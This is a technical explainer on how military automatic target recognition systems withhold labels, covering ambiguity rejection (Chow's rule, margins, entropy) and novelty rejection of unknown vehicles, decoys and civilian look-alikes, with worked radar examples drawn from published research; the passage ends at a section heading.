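# Ambiguity Rejection and Novelty Rejection in Military Target Recognition: Unseen Types, Decoys and Civilian Look-Alikes

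## How a recognition system names a target, and two reasons for it to decline

Automatic target recognition uses computers to find objects of military interest in sensor data and name their type, for example identifying a shape in a radar image as a T-72 tank. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of radar methods, lists less collateral damage and fewer attacks on friendly forces among the reasons for wanting it. Both depend on correct labels, and a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, so designers often give a system some way to withhold the type.

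A recognition system may decline to name a target for two different reasons. Sometimes the image fits two stored types about equally well, and picking one would be close to guessing. Declining for this reason is called ambiguity rejection. Sometimes the object belongs to none of the stored types, so any name would be wrong. Declining because no stored type fits well enough is called novelty rejection. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because a mechanism that provides one kind of rejection does not automatically provide the other.

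### From sensor image to label

The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* simplifies the standard design to two parts, a detector that scans the image for possible targets and a classifier that rejects false detections and can assign a type to the rest. Working systems have more stages. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, describe the one at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. A "cuer" searches the whole radar image for vehicle-like objects. A machine-learned filter then removes trees, buildings and other background, which radar engineers call clutter. An "indexer" passes on the likely regions with hypotheses about what they contain, and an "identifier" compares each region with stored signatures. The version built for a US Army demonstration could name 34 military ground vehicles.

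In outline, the system first reduces the image to features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the position and strength of the brightest radar reflections or values that a neural network has learned to compute. It then compares the features with its library, the set of target types on which developers have trained it or for which it holds reference signatures. This gives one score per library type, and the type with the best score becomes the label. Engineers call assigning a label a declaration.

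No library covers every vehicle. An object whose true type is missing from the library is called an unknown type (military papers often write "out-of-library"), and the detector will not keep such objects from reaching the classifier. Bray and Erteza trained a deep network on nine vehicle types to separate vehicles from natural clutter, then tested it on a D7 bulldozer left out of training. The network classified the bulldozer as a target in all 274 images. This is a good result for a detector, and the Sandia slides present it as one, but the bulldozer then goes to an identifier whose library may not include bulldozers.

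### Softmax, the forced decision and the threshold

Most current classifiers are neural networks, and most of these end in a function called softmax. The network first computes a raw score for each library type. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total. For a library of two types, a T-72 and a BMP-2 (a tracked infantry fighting vehicle), with raw scores a and b:

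p(T-72) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)  and  p(BMP-2) = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose a clear image of a T-72 produces raw scores of 5 for the T-72 and 2 for the BMP-2. Since e^5 is about 148.4 and e^2 about 7.4, the T-72 gets a probability of 148.4 / 155.8, or 0.95, and the BMP-2 gets 0.05. The two probabilities add up to one because each exponential is divided by the sum of both. This would be true even for a photograph of a cow, since the formula divides all the probability among the library types and leaves none for "neither".

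A system that must always name the type with the largest output makes a forced decision, so it gives every unknown object the name of some type in its library. A designer can add an extra output labelled "other", but a network learns what belongs there only from examples, and no training set can cover every object outside the library.

The common way to avoid the forced decision is to use the largest softmax output as a confidence score and abstain when it is too low. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) write that the system gives the label if the score exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. To choose τ, developers run the classifier on labelled images kept out of training and sort the confidence scores. If they want labels on 85 percent of such images, they set τ so that the lowest 15 percent of scores fall below it. The idea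 of abstaining when the best answer is not probable enough goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked out the optimal rule in 1970.

One should not read the confidence score as a literal probability of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and looked at the images it got wrong. Its average confidence score on them was 80 percent. The scores still carried information, because correct answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, and a threshold needs only that ordering. Bray and Erteza add a reason specific to the military case: an identifier cannot compute its confidence correctly without knowing the ratio of targets to confusers, and in the field nobody knows that ratio. (A confuser is an object outside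 the target set that testers include to see whether the system rejects it.)

### Four inputs and the two refusals

Take the two-type library again, T-72 and BMP-2, and give the system four objects.

The first object is a real BMP-2 in a poor image. The raw scores are 2.1 for the T-72 and 2.4 for the BMP-2, and softmax turns them into 0.43 and 0.57. With τ at 0.9, the system withholds the label. This is ambiguity rejection, and it seems the right outcome, since the true type is in the library but the image is too poor to distinguish between the two.

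The next case is a T-72 of a version absent from the training images, perhaps with added armour blocks or external fuel drums. Whether the system should decline depends on how finely the library divides vehicles. If the label "T-72" is meant to cover every version, the best output is "T-72". If each version counts as a separate type, or if the additions change the image so much that no stored signature fits, novelty rejection seems appropriate.

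A decoy T-72, put out to draw fire, calls for novelty rejection because its true type is not in the library. However, its makers have tried to make its features as close as possible to those of the real tank. An unknown type whose features are close to those of a library type is a near-known unknown.

The last example, a civilian tractor, also calls for novelty rejection. It resembles the armoured vehicles only loosely, but it is metal and vehicle-sized, and it may run on tracks.

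*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, defines the distinction formally. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model has failed to capture the true relation between features and label. The classes may overlap, so that the same features can come from either, or the chosen kind of model may be too simple to draw the boundary correctly. More training data of the same kind often fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection, which older papers call "outlier rejection" or "distance rejection", applies when an input is too dissimilar to anything in the training set. The survey lists several causes: no training set contains every situation, someone may construct an input to mislead the classifier, a sensor may break, or the world may change after training. Ruggieri and Pugnana make the same distinction in terms of uncertainty.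 For them, ambiguity rejection deals with randomness that no further learning would remove, and novelty rejection with a lack of knowledge that further learning could remove.

The survey's definition of ambiguity rejection is slightly wider than the one used here, which covers only cases where two or more library types fit about equally well. The difference in how novelty is defined matters more. Hendrickx and colleagues define it by distance from the training examples, whereas a commander wants to know whether the object's type is in the library. The two criteria will usually give the same result for the tractor. But even a method that measures distance perfectly could reject the unseen T-72 version, because its image lies far from every stored example although its type may be in the library. The same method could accept a good decoy, whose image lies close to the stored examples although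 its type is not in the library.

### Counting labels, refusals and errors

A test has to show both how often the system gives a label and what it does with objects it should not label. The table gives invented results for the two-type library, with 100 images each of T-72s, BMP-2s and unknown types. The threshold is set so that the system labels 85 percent of the library vehicles.

| True type | Labelled "T-72" | Labelled "BMP-2" | No label | Total |
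|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 84 | 4 | 12 | 100 |
| BMP-2 | 6 | 76 | 18 | 100 |
| Unknown type | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |

The declaration rate is the share of inputs to which the system gives a type label. Ruggieri and Pugnana, like most machine-learning authors, call it coverage. It is 77 percent over all 300 images (230 / 300) and 85 percent over the 200 library vehicles alone (170 / 200). Accuracy on declared inputs is the share of given labels that are correct. Among library vehicles, the system gave 170 labels and got 160 right, which is 94 percent. A developer who tests only on library types will report this figure. With the unknown types included, the system gave 230 labels and still got 160 right, which is 70 percent.

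The false known acceptance rate is the share of inputs from unknown types that the system labels as a library type. In the table it is 60 of 100, and under a forced decision it would be 100 percent. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a nearly complementary measure, the confuser rejection rate, which is the percentage of confusers that the system rejects. The confuser rejection rate would be 40 percent here if testers had used the unknown vehicles as confusers and every library type as a target.

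All of these numbers change when the threshold moves. Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, when they want a figure that does not depend on the threshold. The curve, which engineers developed in the 1950s to evaluate radar, plots correct acceptances against false ones at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also use. If three known inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 and two unknown inputs score 0.97 and 0.60, the known input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 67 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100.

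A high AUROC does not guarantee a low false known acceptance rate. If every known input scored above 0.98 and every unknown one between 0.95 and 0.97, the AUROC would be 100 percent, but a system with its threshold at 0.9 would still assign a library label to every unknown object. The AUROC describes how well some threshold could do, not how to find that threshold without examples of the unknown types. According to the textbook chapter, a threshold chosen on test data is not guaranteed to perform as well on new data.

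### Radar images and the MSTAR vehicles

Much of the published evidence on military vehicles comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and in bad weather. As Doerry and Dickey explain in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?*, the radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of a pulse. Fine detail along the flight path would need an antenna often several hundred metres long, so the aircraft collects echoes while it flies that distance and a computer combines them as if one long antenna had received them. The resulting image looks little like a photograph. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, describe such images as noisy, low in resolution and geometrically distorted. The pattern of bright spots also changes radically as the vehicle turns.

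The usual test set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia produced in 1995 and 1996. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, describe its public part as 17,096 small images of single objects at a resolution of one foot. Ten of the eleven object types are vehicles, including the T-72, the BMP-2, the D7 bulldozer and a ZIL-131 truck, and the other is SLICY, a simple geometric test object. The collection contains eleven individual T-72s, some with fuel drums or reactive armour, and three BMP-2s. Every other type is represented by a single specimen, so a classifier trained on MSTAR learns the BTR-70, for example, from one particular vehicle.

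Wise and colleagues use the bulldozer, the truck and SLICY only as confusers. In the ten-class test that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list as standard, the bulldozer and truck are ordinary library types, so a reader of MSTAR results has to check what each experimenter put in the library before comparing rejection figures. By convention, experimenters train on images taken at a radar depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees, a small change of view. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf complain that the background in the images helps to identify the vehicle, and that developers know the test images in advance, which in their view makes the evaluation unrealistic.

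## Ambiguity rejection: declining between two known types

If a system withholds every label with a confidence score below 0.9, its designers need a reason for choosing 0.9 rather than 0.6. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) justifies the choice of threshold by assigning a penalty to each refusal. The poor BMP-2 image from the earlier example, for which softmax gave 0.57 to the BMP-2 and 0.43 to the T-72, illustrates this.

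### Chow's rule

Let a correct label cost nothing, a wrong label cost 1, and a refusal cost c, a number between 0 and 1. At c = 0.1, ten refusals are as bad as one wrong label. Write p for the posterior probability of the top type, which is the probability that this type is the true one given the image. If the system names that type, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

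If it declines, the cost is c. Declining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should decline when

p < 1 − c

No other type needs checking, because every other type has a lower posterior and would cost more to name.

For the poor image, naming the BMP-2 has an expected loss of 0.43. If a refusal has a loss of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the system should decline. If a refusal has a loss of 0.45, perhaps because an unnamed vehicle will get away, the threshold drops to 0.55 and the system should report a BMP-2 despite a 43 percent chance of error. With two types in the library, the top posterior cannot fall below 0.5, so the system should never decline if the loss from a refusal exceeds 0.5.

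Some errors can be worse than others. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, give a general rule: compute the expected loss of each possible label, choose the label with the lowest, and decline if that loss exceeds the loss of a refusal. Suppose the library holds the T-72 and a friendly M1 tank, with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1. Calling an M1 a T-72 has a loss of 10, calling a T-72 an M1 has a loss of 1, and a refusal has a loss of 0.3. The label "T-72" then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the label "M1" has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the system should decline. If both errors had a loss of 1, the threshold would be 0.7 and the system would name the T-72.

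Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rate alone. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the system decline another 2 percent of images. Those images all had top posteriors between 0.90 and 0.91, so 9 to 10 percent of their labels would have been wrong, and declining them removes errors on about 0.19 percent of all images. By adding up such steps, a developer could calculate the error rate without knowing any vehicle's true type.

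This reasoning holds only if the posteriors are correct and the true type is in the library. If the true type is missing, naming the top type incurs a loss of 1 whatever the value of p (a later section covers the consequences). Even for library types, the posteriors are only the classifier's estimates.

### The risk-coverage curve

Few commanders could say whether a refusal is 0.1 or 0.2 times as bad as an error, so developers often plot the whole trade-off and choose a point on it. The plot has the declaration rate, or coverage, on one axis and risk, the share of declared labels that are wrong, on the other. The invented test in the first section gives one point, a declaration rate of 85 percent and a risk of about 6 percent on the library vehicles.

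To draw the rest, a developer sorts the test images by confidence score and accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. In an example with ten images, the classifier gets three wrong, those ranked sixth, ninth and tenth. The last column shows what the risk would be if the three errors had ranked last.

| Images labelled | Declaration rate | Wrong labels | Risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
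|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The area under this curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different areas, because the area depends on where the errors fall in the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the distance from a real curve to the curve a perfect ranking would give. In the example, that distance is 14 points at a declaration rate of 70 percent.

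*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to pick the operating point. A developer can fix the declaration rate and minimise the risk, or cap the risk and label as many images as the cap allows. The system in the table could label eight images out of ten with risk capped at 15 percent, and five if no errors are allowed.

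### Separate thresholds and rejection windows

When the estimated posteriors contain errors, a single threshold for all types is no longer the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each type. Turnbaugh's 2009 dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, credits Fumera and colleagues with the idea.

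Suppose a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of 0.1, so that Chow's threshold is 0.9. The classifier is overconfident about T-72s and underconfident about BMP-2s: T-72 labels with a confidence of 0.92 are right only 80 percent of the time, while BMP-2 labels with a confidence of 0.85 are right 95 percent of the time. The single threshold accepts the T-72 labels, with an expected loss of 0.20, and refuses the BMP-2 labels, which would have had an expected loss of only 0.05. Raising the threshold would reject more correct BMP-2 labels, and lowering it would accept more wrong T-72 labels. Separate thresholds, such as 0.97 for the T-72 and 0.80 for the BMP-2, could fix both problems, but the developer needs labelled images of every type to set them. In MSTAR, a threshold for the BTR-70 would be based on images of a single vehicle.

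For problems with two types, Turnbaugh describes a rejection window that Laine and Albrecht used in earlier work. The system withholds the label if the posterior for one type, here the T-72, falls inside an interval, which developers place using the receiver operating characteristic curve. With a centre of 0.6 and a half-width of 0.2, the system declines between 0.4 and 0.8, so it rejects the poor BMP-2 image, whose T-72 posterior is 0.43. It labels an object a T-72 if the T-72 posterior is above 0.8, and a BMP-2 if that posterior is below 0.4, which means a BMP-2 posterior above 0.6. The two types therefore have different thresholds. Centring the window on 0.5 would make them equal, as in Chow's rule.

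### Entropy and the margin between the two best scores

Chow's rule uses only the top posterior. Entropy uses all of them and measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... )

The poor BMP-2 image has an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two types, and the clear T-72 image, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Turnbaugh reports that Friend computed the entropy of every training image, set each type's threshold at a chosen quantile of that type's values, and withheld the label from any test image whose entropy exceeded the threshold for its most probable type.

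Entropy also depends on how probability is spread among the losing types, which does not affect the expected cost of an error when all errors cost the same. If a classifier with ten types in its library gives one image a probability of 0.9 for the top type and 0.1 for a single rival, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives another image 0.9 for the top type and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the nine rivals, the entropy is 0.79 bits. With equal error costs, Chow's rule treats the two images the same.

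Turnbaugh's own method withholds the label if the gap between the two best scores is smaller than a chosen percentage of the range of scores for that image. The reasoning is that a label is hard to give mainly when two types are hard to tell apart. In the AFIT example the eight scores are 0.48, 0.42, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The gap between the best two is 0.06 and the range is 0.48 − 0.01 = 0.47. If the chosen percentage is 10, the gap must be at least 0.047, so the system declares the first type. If it is 20, the gap must be at least 0.094, so the system outputs a non-declaration, the military term for withholding the label.

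Turnbaugh lists two advantages. The test depends only on how this image compares with the library, not on how other images scored. It also works on similarity scores that are not probabilities, so nobody has to estimate beforehand how common each type is. The dissertation pairs the test with a separate detector for unknown types, which a later section describes. However, the calculation leaves out how serious an error would be. The eight scores happen to add up to one. If they were true posteriors, the first type would be wrong 52 percent of the time, and under Chow's rule the system would decline whenever a refusal was considered less than 52 percent as bad as an error. Under the 10 percent margin, the system accepts the label. A developer has to tune the percentage against measured errors because the method doesn't tie it to how serious they are.

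### Which score to threshold

In a library of two types, the choice of ambiguity score hardly matters. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), working with photographs of birds in two classes, points out that the largest softmax output, the entropy and the margin all rank the images in the same order. With three types, the rankings can differ. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compares an image with posteriors of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and one with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger margin, 0.32 against 0.21. By the margin, the first image is more ambiguous, yet by Chow's costs it is the safer one to label, provided the probabilities are right.

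*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) shows that the ideal score for deciding whether to decline an image is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the image among those the classifier gets right, divided by its probability among those it gets wrong. Ranking images by their largest softmax output gives the same order if, for each image, that output equals the chance that the label is correct. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) calls this strong calibration. In the weaker kind, 90 percent of all labels scored at 0.9 are correct, but some of those images may be much harder than others. Ordinary calibration tests check only the weaker kind.

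Heng and Soh prove a similar result for the margin between the two largest raw scores, before softmax, on the further condition that the top two types hold nearly all the probability, as they do when an image is caught between two types. This margin is 0.3 for the poor BMP-2 image and 3 for the clear T-72. It equals the log odds of the leading type against the runner-up. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the margin unchanged, and dividing all raw scores by a constant does not change the order of the images. In Heng and Soh's tests the margin generally did better than the largest softmax output, and Liang and colleagues also favour margins on raw scores. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, cautions that immunity to such shifts follows from algebra, but whether the margin separates right labels from wrong ones still has to be measured.

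Developers often try to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant before softmax. *Knowing When to Answer* holds that this cannot help because it preserves the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot disagree. With a constant of 0.5, the top probabilities for Kuboyama's two images become 0.70 and 0.75, and the second image overtakes the first. In practice the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the distance to perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because averaging reorders the images. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) suggests that rescaling achieves so little partly because the score uses only the final outputs, one per class, and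 leaves out most of what the network computed about the image.

No score is best in every case. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, including networks with an extra "abstain" output and networks trained for a chosen declaration rate. They found no clear winner, and most differences were not statistically significant. Kuboyama tested the largest softmax output, entropy and the probability margin on pretrained image classifiers, and each score came out best at least once in the first four comparisons. Across all ten comparisons, identifying the best score required the true labels of 68 to 91 percent of the 10,000 test images. These studies mostly use photographs, text and tables, so they are weak evidence for preferring any one score on radar images. The largest softmax output is a reasonable baseline, and a developer who can train and run several networks has good reason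 to average their outputs.

### Why an image is ambiguous, and what would help

The right response to a refusal depends on whether the ambiguity comes from overlap between the types or from a model too simple for the problem.

In a case of overlap, 57 percent of all the vehicles that would produce exactly the features in the poor image might be BMP-2s, and more training images of the same kind would only confirm that figure. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that overlap can be seen as a matter of missing features, and another image can supply them. Suppose a second image, from a different angle, gives odds of 4 to 1 for the BMP-2. If the two types were equally common and the errors in the two images are independent, the odds multiply to 0.57/0.43 × 4, or about 5.3, which is a probability of 0.84. That is still below 0.9, but a third image with the same odds would raise it to about 0.95 and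 the system could declare. Radar signatures depend strongly on angle, so an image from a new angle may well add information. But if the same part of the vehicle is hidden in both images, they lack the same features, and multiplying their odds would overstate the confidence.

If two types share a hull and differ only in their radios, radar images from any angle cannot distinguish them. Only another kind of sensor, such as a receiver that picks up the radio signals, could separate them.

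A model can be too simple to separate two types even when the images contain enough information to do so. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, the length of the bright patch, and can draw only one dividing line. T-72s produce medium lengths, while BMP-2s produce short or long ones depending on the angle. Two dividing lines would separate the types perfectly, but with only one, the model may do best by outputting something near 50 percent for every length. Another look at the target would give a different length but the same useless output. Another sensor would help only if its features happened to suit such a simple model. The solution is a more complex model, although Hendrickx and colleagues warn that such models take more resources to train, often need more data and are more likely to fit chance patterns in the training set.

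Developers can test for the second cause by training a larger network on the same vehicles. Rabanser and Papernot trained networks of increasing size on the same photographs and found that the larger ones came closer to perfect ordering. They also found a shortfall, which they regard as irreducible, on images whose labels human annotators disputed. If the larger network gives correct, confident labels to held-out images that the smaller one refused, the smaller model's limits caused the refusals. If the refusals remain, overlap is the likelier cause, and another radar pass or a different sensor would help more than further training.

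## Novelty rejection: declining because no known type fits

Another radar pass or a larger network can sometimes settle a choice between a T-72 and a BMP-2, but neither will help if the vehicle is a bulldozer and the library holds only those two types. Novelty rejection must therefore test whether the input could show any type in the library.

The posterior probabilities in Chow's rule cannot provide that test. Bayes' rule computes the posterior of type i for an image with features x as

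P(i | x) = f(x | i) P(i) / f(x)

Here P(i) is the proportion of type i among library vehicles, and f(x | i) is the density of type i at x, which measures how closely packed that type's images are around the features x. The denominator f(x), called the mixture density, is the sum of f(x | i) P(i) over all library types. Dividing by it removes information about whether features like x are common or rare in the library. If the density at x were a thousand times lower for every type, the posteriors would be the same.

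### Distance rejection

The oldest remedy, called distance rejection, is to decline when f(x) falls below a constant. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit the idea to Dubuisson and Masson (1993). Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, applied it alongside Chow's rule. They had measurements from one fresh and one worn converter, and collecting data at every stage of wear in between would have cost too much. Their system withheld a label when the top posterior was below 0.7 or the mixture density was below 0.02.

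The link between density and distance is simplest when each type's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. The density then falls steadily with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the type's mean, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its square is

d² = (x − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − v)

where v is the type's mean and Σ its covariance matrix. With two features this becomes

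d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the deviations from the mean, each divided by that feature's standard deviation, and r is the correlation between the features.

As an invented example, let the features be the length and width of the bright patch in a radar image. T-72s average 7.0 by 3.6 metres and BMP-2s 6.7 by 3.1. Both types have standard deviations of 0.2 metres in length and 0.15 in width, and a correlation of 0.5. A bulldozer gives a patch of 6.4 by 3.75 metres. Compared with a T-72 it is three standard deviations too short and one too wide, so

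d² = (9 + 3 + 1) / 0.75 = 17.3

A patch three standard deviations below the mean length and one below the mean width would score only (9 − 3 + 1) / 0.75 = 9.3, because short T-72 patches also tend to be narrow.

To set the threshold, the developer computes d² for T-72 images kept out of training, since the mean and covariance fit the training images better than they will fit new ones. If the 190th smallest of 200 such values is 6.4, a threshold of 6.4 accepts 95 percent of those images. If the bell shape held exactly, the threshold would be about 6.0. The system declines as novel any input whose d² exceeds the threshold for every library type. The table uses 6.4 for both types and assumes that they are equally common.

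| Object | Patch (m) | d² to T-72 | d² to BMP-2 | Posterior for T-72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer | 6.4 × 3.75 | 17.3 | 36.7 | 0.9999 |
| Vehicle midway between the types | 6.85 × 3.35 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| Decoy T-72 | 6.95 × 3.55 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.99 |

Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 classifies the bulldozer as a T-72 and rejects the midway vehicle. The distance test accepts the midway vehicle and rejects the bulldozer. Both tests accept the decoy.

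Le Capitaine and Frélicot point out that distance-based scores need not add up to one, which makes it easier to tell ambiguity from novelty. One score they describe is α / (α + d²), where α is a constant. With α at 6.4, the bulldozer scores 0.27 for the T-72 and 0.15 for the BMP-2, while the midway vehicle scores 0.70 for both. Low scores for every type suggest novelty, and high scores for more than one suggest ambiguity.

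A distance test can filter inputs before they reach the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that developers can add such a filter to an existing classifier without retraining it. But the filter cannot take the classifier's errors into account, so this arrangement usually serves only novelty rejection.

### The ideal rule and the density nobody has

A distance threshold is based entirely on library vehicles. Whether it is a good threshold depends also on where the unknown types lie. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give the best possible rule. Let c be the weight on refusing a library vehicle and 1 − c the weight on accepting an unknown one, both already adjusted for how common each kind of object is. At features x, refusing costs c × f_library(x), and accepting costs (1 − c) × f_unknown(x).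 The system should therefore decline when

f_unknown(x) / f_library(x) > c / (1 − c)

With c at 0.2, it should decline when the unknown types' density is more than a quarter of the library's. This likelihood ratio is the novelty counterpart of Chow's rule, which Narasimhan and colleagues derive from the same general formula. If a developer cares about both kinds of mistake, the general rule is to decline when

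(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × f_unknown(x) / f_library(x) > c_in

where p is the top posterior, c_in the weight on refusing a library vehicle and c_out the weight on accepting an unknown one. The first term rises with ambiguity and the second with novelty.

The numerator is difficult to obtain because it requires the density of the unknown types. Narasimhan and colleagues say that one can scarcely expect to have this density, since the problem exists because those types are missing from the data. The weights are also uncertain because they depend on the ratio of library vehicles to others in the field, which Bray and Erteza noted that nobody knows. Every method of novelty rejection therefore relies on some assumption about the unknown types, stated or not.

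Distance rejection assumes that unknown types are spread evenly over the feature space. Suppose they are equally likely to appear anywhere between 3 and 13 metres long and between 1 and 6 metres wide. This area is 50 square metres, so their density is 0.02 per square metre throughout. With c at 0.2, the ideal rule then declines whenever the library's density is below 0.08. At the bulldozer's measurements, the library's density is about 0.0005, so the ratio of unknown to library density is about 38 and the system declines. At the midway vehicle's measurements, the ratio is 0.013, so the system does not decline for novelty. If most unknown vehicles were instead decoys, clustered as tightly around the T-72's mean as real T-72s are, the ideal rule might decline everything that looks like a T-72, including the real ones.

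Boatas and colleagues made the even-spread assumption explicit. They drew a region of feature space beyond the worn converter, gave it a uniform density and treated it as a separate class for converters in even worse condition. A target recognition system could do the same with a region for vehicles larger than any in its library. Boatas and colleagues concede that the uniform density wrongly describes the shape of the class, and that the region becomes hard to draw when there are many features.

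Other methods replace the uniform density with data. Developers can train on known negatives, such as bulldozers and trucks, on the assumption that future unknown types will resemble these. Narasimhan and colleagues also propose learning from a "wild" sample that mixes library and unknown objects. A military system could use imagery from the area of operations, but this would help only if the vehicles there stayed much the same. Methods such as OpenMax, explained in a later section, use only library data and rely on assumptions about how features behave at the edge of each type.

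### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned the even-spread assumption into something a developer can try to minimise during training. They call the part of feature space far from any training example of a type "open space". The open space risk of a classifier for that type is

R = (volume of open space that gets the type's label) / (total volume that gets the type's label)

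with both volumes measured inside a region large enough to hold all the training examples. Training then minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data.

The region here is the 50 square metres above, and anything outside the T-72's acceptance ellipse, where d² is 6.4 or less, counts as far from the training examples. The ellipse covers about 0.5 square metres. A classifier forced to choose between the two types divides the plane with a line and labels almost everything wider than about 3.4 metres a T-72. That area is roughly 26 square metres, so the classifier's open space risk is about 98 percent. A threshold on the confidence score barely changes this, because the posteriors get closer to 0 or 1 away from the line. Rejecting anything with d² above 6.4 reduces the risk to zero.

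Open space risk measures volume, regardless of how many vehicles fall in it. The decoy in the table lies almost at the centre of the ellipse, outside any open space, so a classifier with zero open space risk would still accept it. The result also depends on what counts as "far", which the definition leaves to the designer.

### What the library alone cannot teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that more library images do not, in general, remove the need for assumptions. They call a problem learnable if some training method, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error in every situation the theory allows. Here the training data come only from the library, while the test data mix library and unknown types in an unknown proportion.

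One obstacle is that unknown types can overlap with known ones. Suppose some decoys produce exactly the same features as real T-72s. The best policy is to name all objects with those features T-72s if 10 percent of them are decoys, and to refuse them all if 90 percent are. The training images of real T-72s are identical in both cases, so no training method can determine which policy is right. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes the problem unlearnable if one available rule is perfect on library types alone and another is perfect on unknown types alone. Naming everything a T-72 and refusing everything are two such rules in this example.

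Removing the overlap is not enough, because any finite set of training images leaves gaps where an unknown type could fall. Fang and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the failure remains when the designer may use any rule, and even when the number of training images needed may vary between situations with no common limit.

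Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions that make the problem learnable, and the simplest is a minimum gap. Suppose no unknown vehicle's measurements come within 0.3 metres of any that a library vehicle can produce. The system can then accept every input within 0.3 metres of some training image and refuse the rest. It will never accept an unknown type, and it will refuse fewer library vehicles as training images accumulate. If the library's features also stay within a known range, the developer can calculate in advance how many images are enough. The gap is not needed if either the library or the unknown types have a sufficiently smooth density and the two do not overlap.

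This is distance rejection again, and its guarantee depends on the 0.3-metre gap. Nobody can measure that gap without examples of the unknown types, and decoy makers try to close it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction with standard image collections. Telling handwritten digits from colour photographs is learnable because the two are far apart. Telling one collection of small photographs from a similar one may not be, and they call a theory of such near cases an open question. They also extend the impossibility results to the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain them.

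A developer can therefore hope for reliable rejection of tractors and cars if the features separate them well from tanks. No amount of library imagery can guarantee reliable rejection of decoys and close relatives of library types, though a new sensor might if it separated them in ways the radar features do not. The positive results also assume that the training images fairly represent each type as the system will encounter it. MSTAR includes only one BTR-70, and ten thousand more images of that vehicle would not show how other BTR-70s differ from it.

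These theorems cover the worst case, so methods without a guarantee may still work. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties the theorems do not assume. Fang and colleagues advise developers not to expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Why a density model can rate the unfamiliar as familiar

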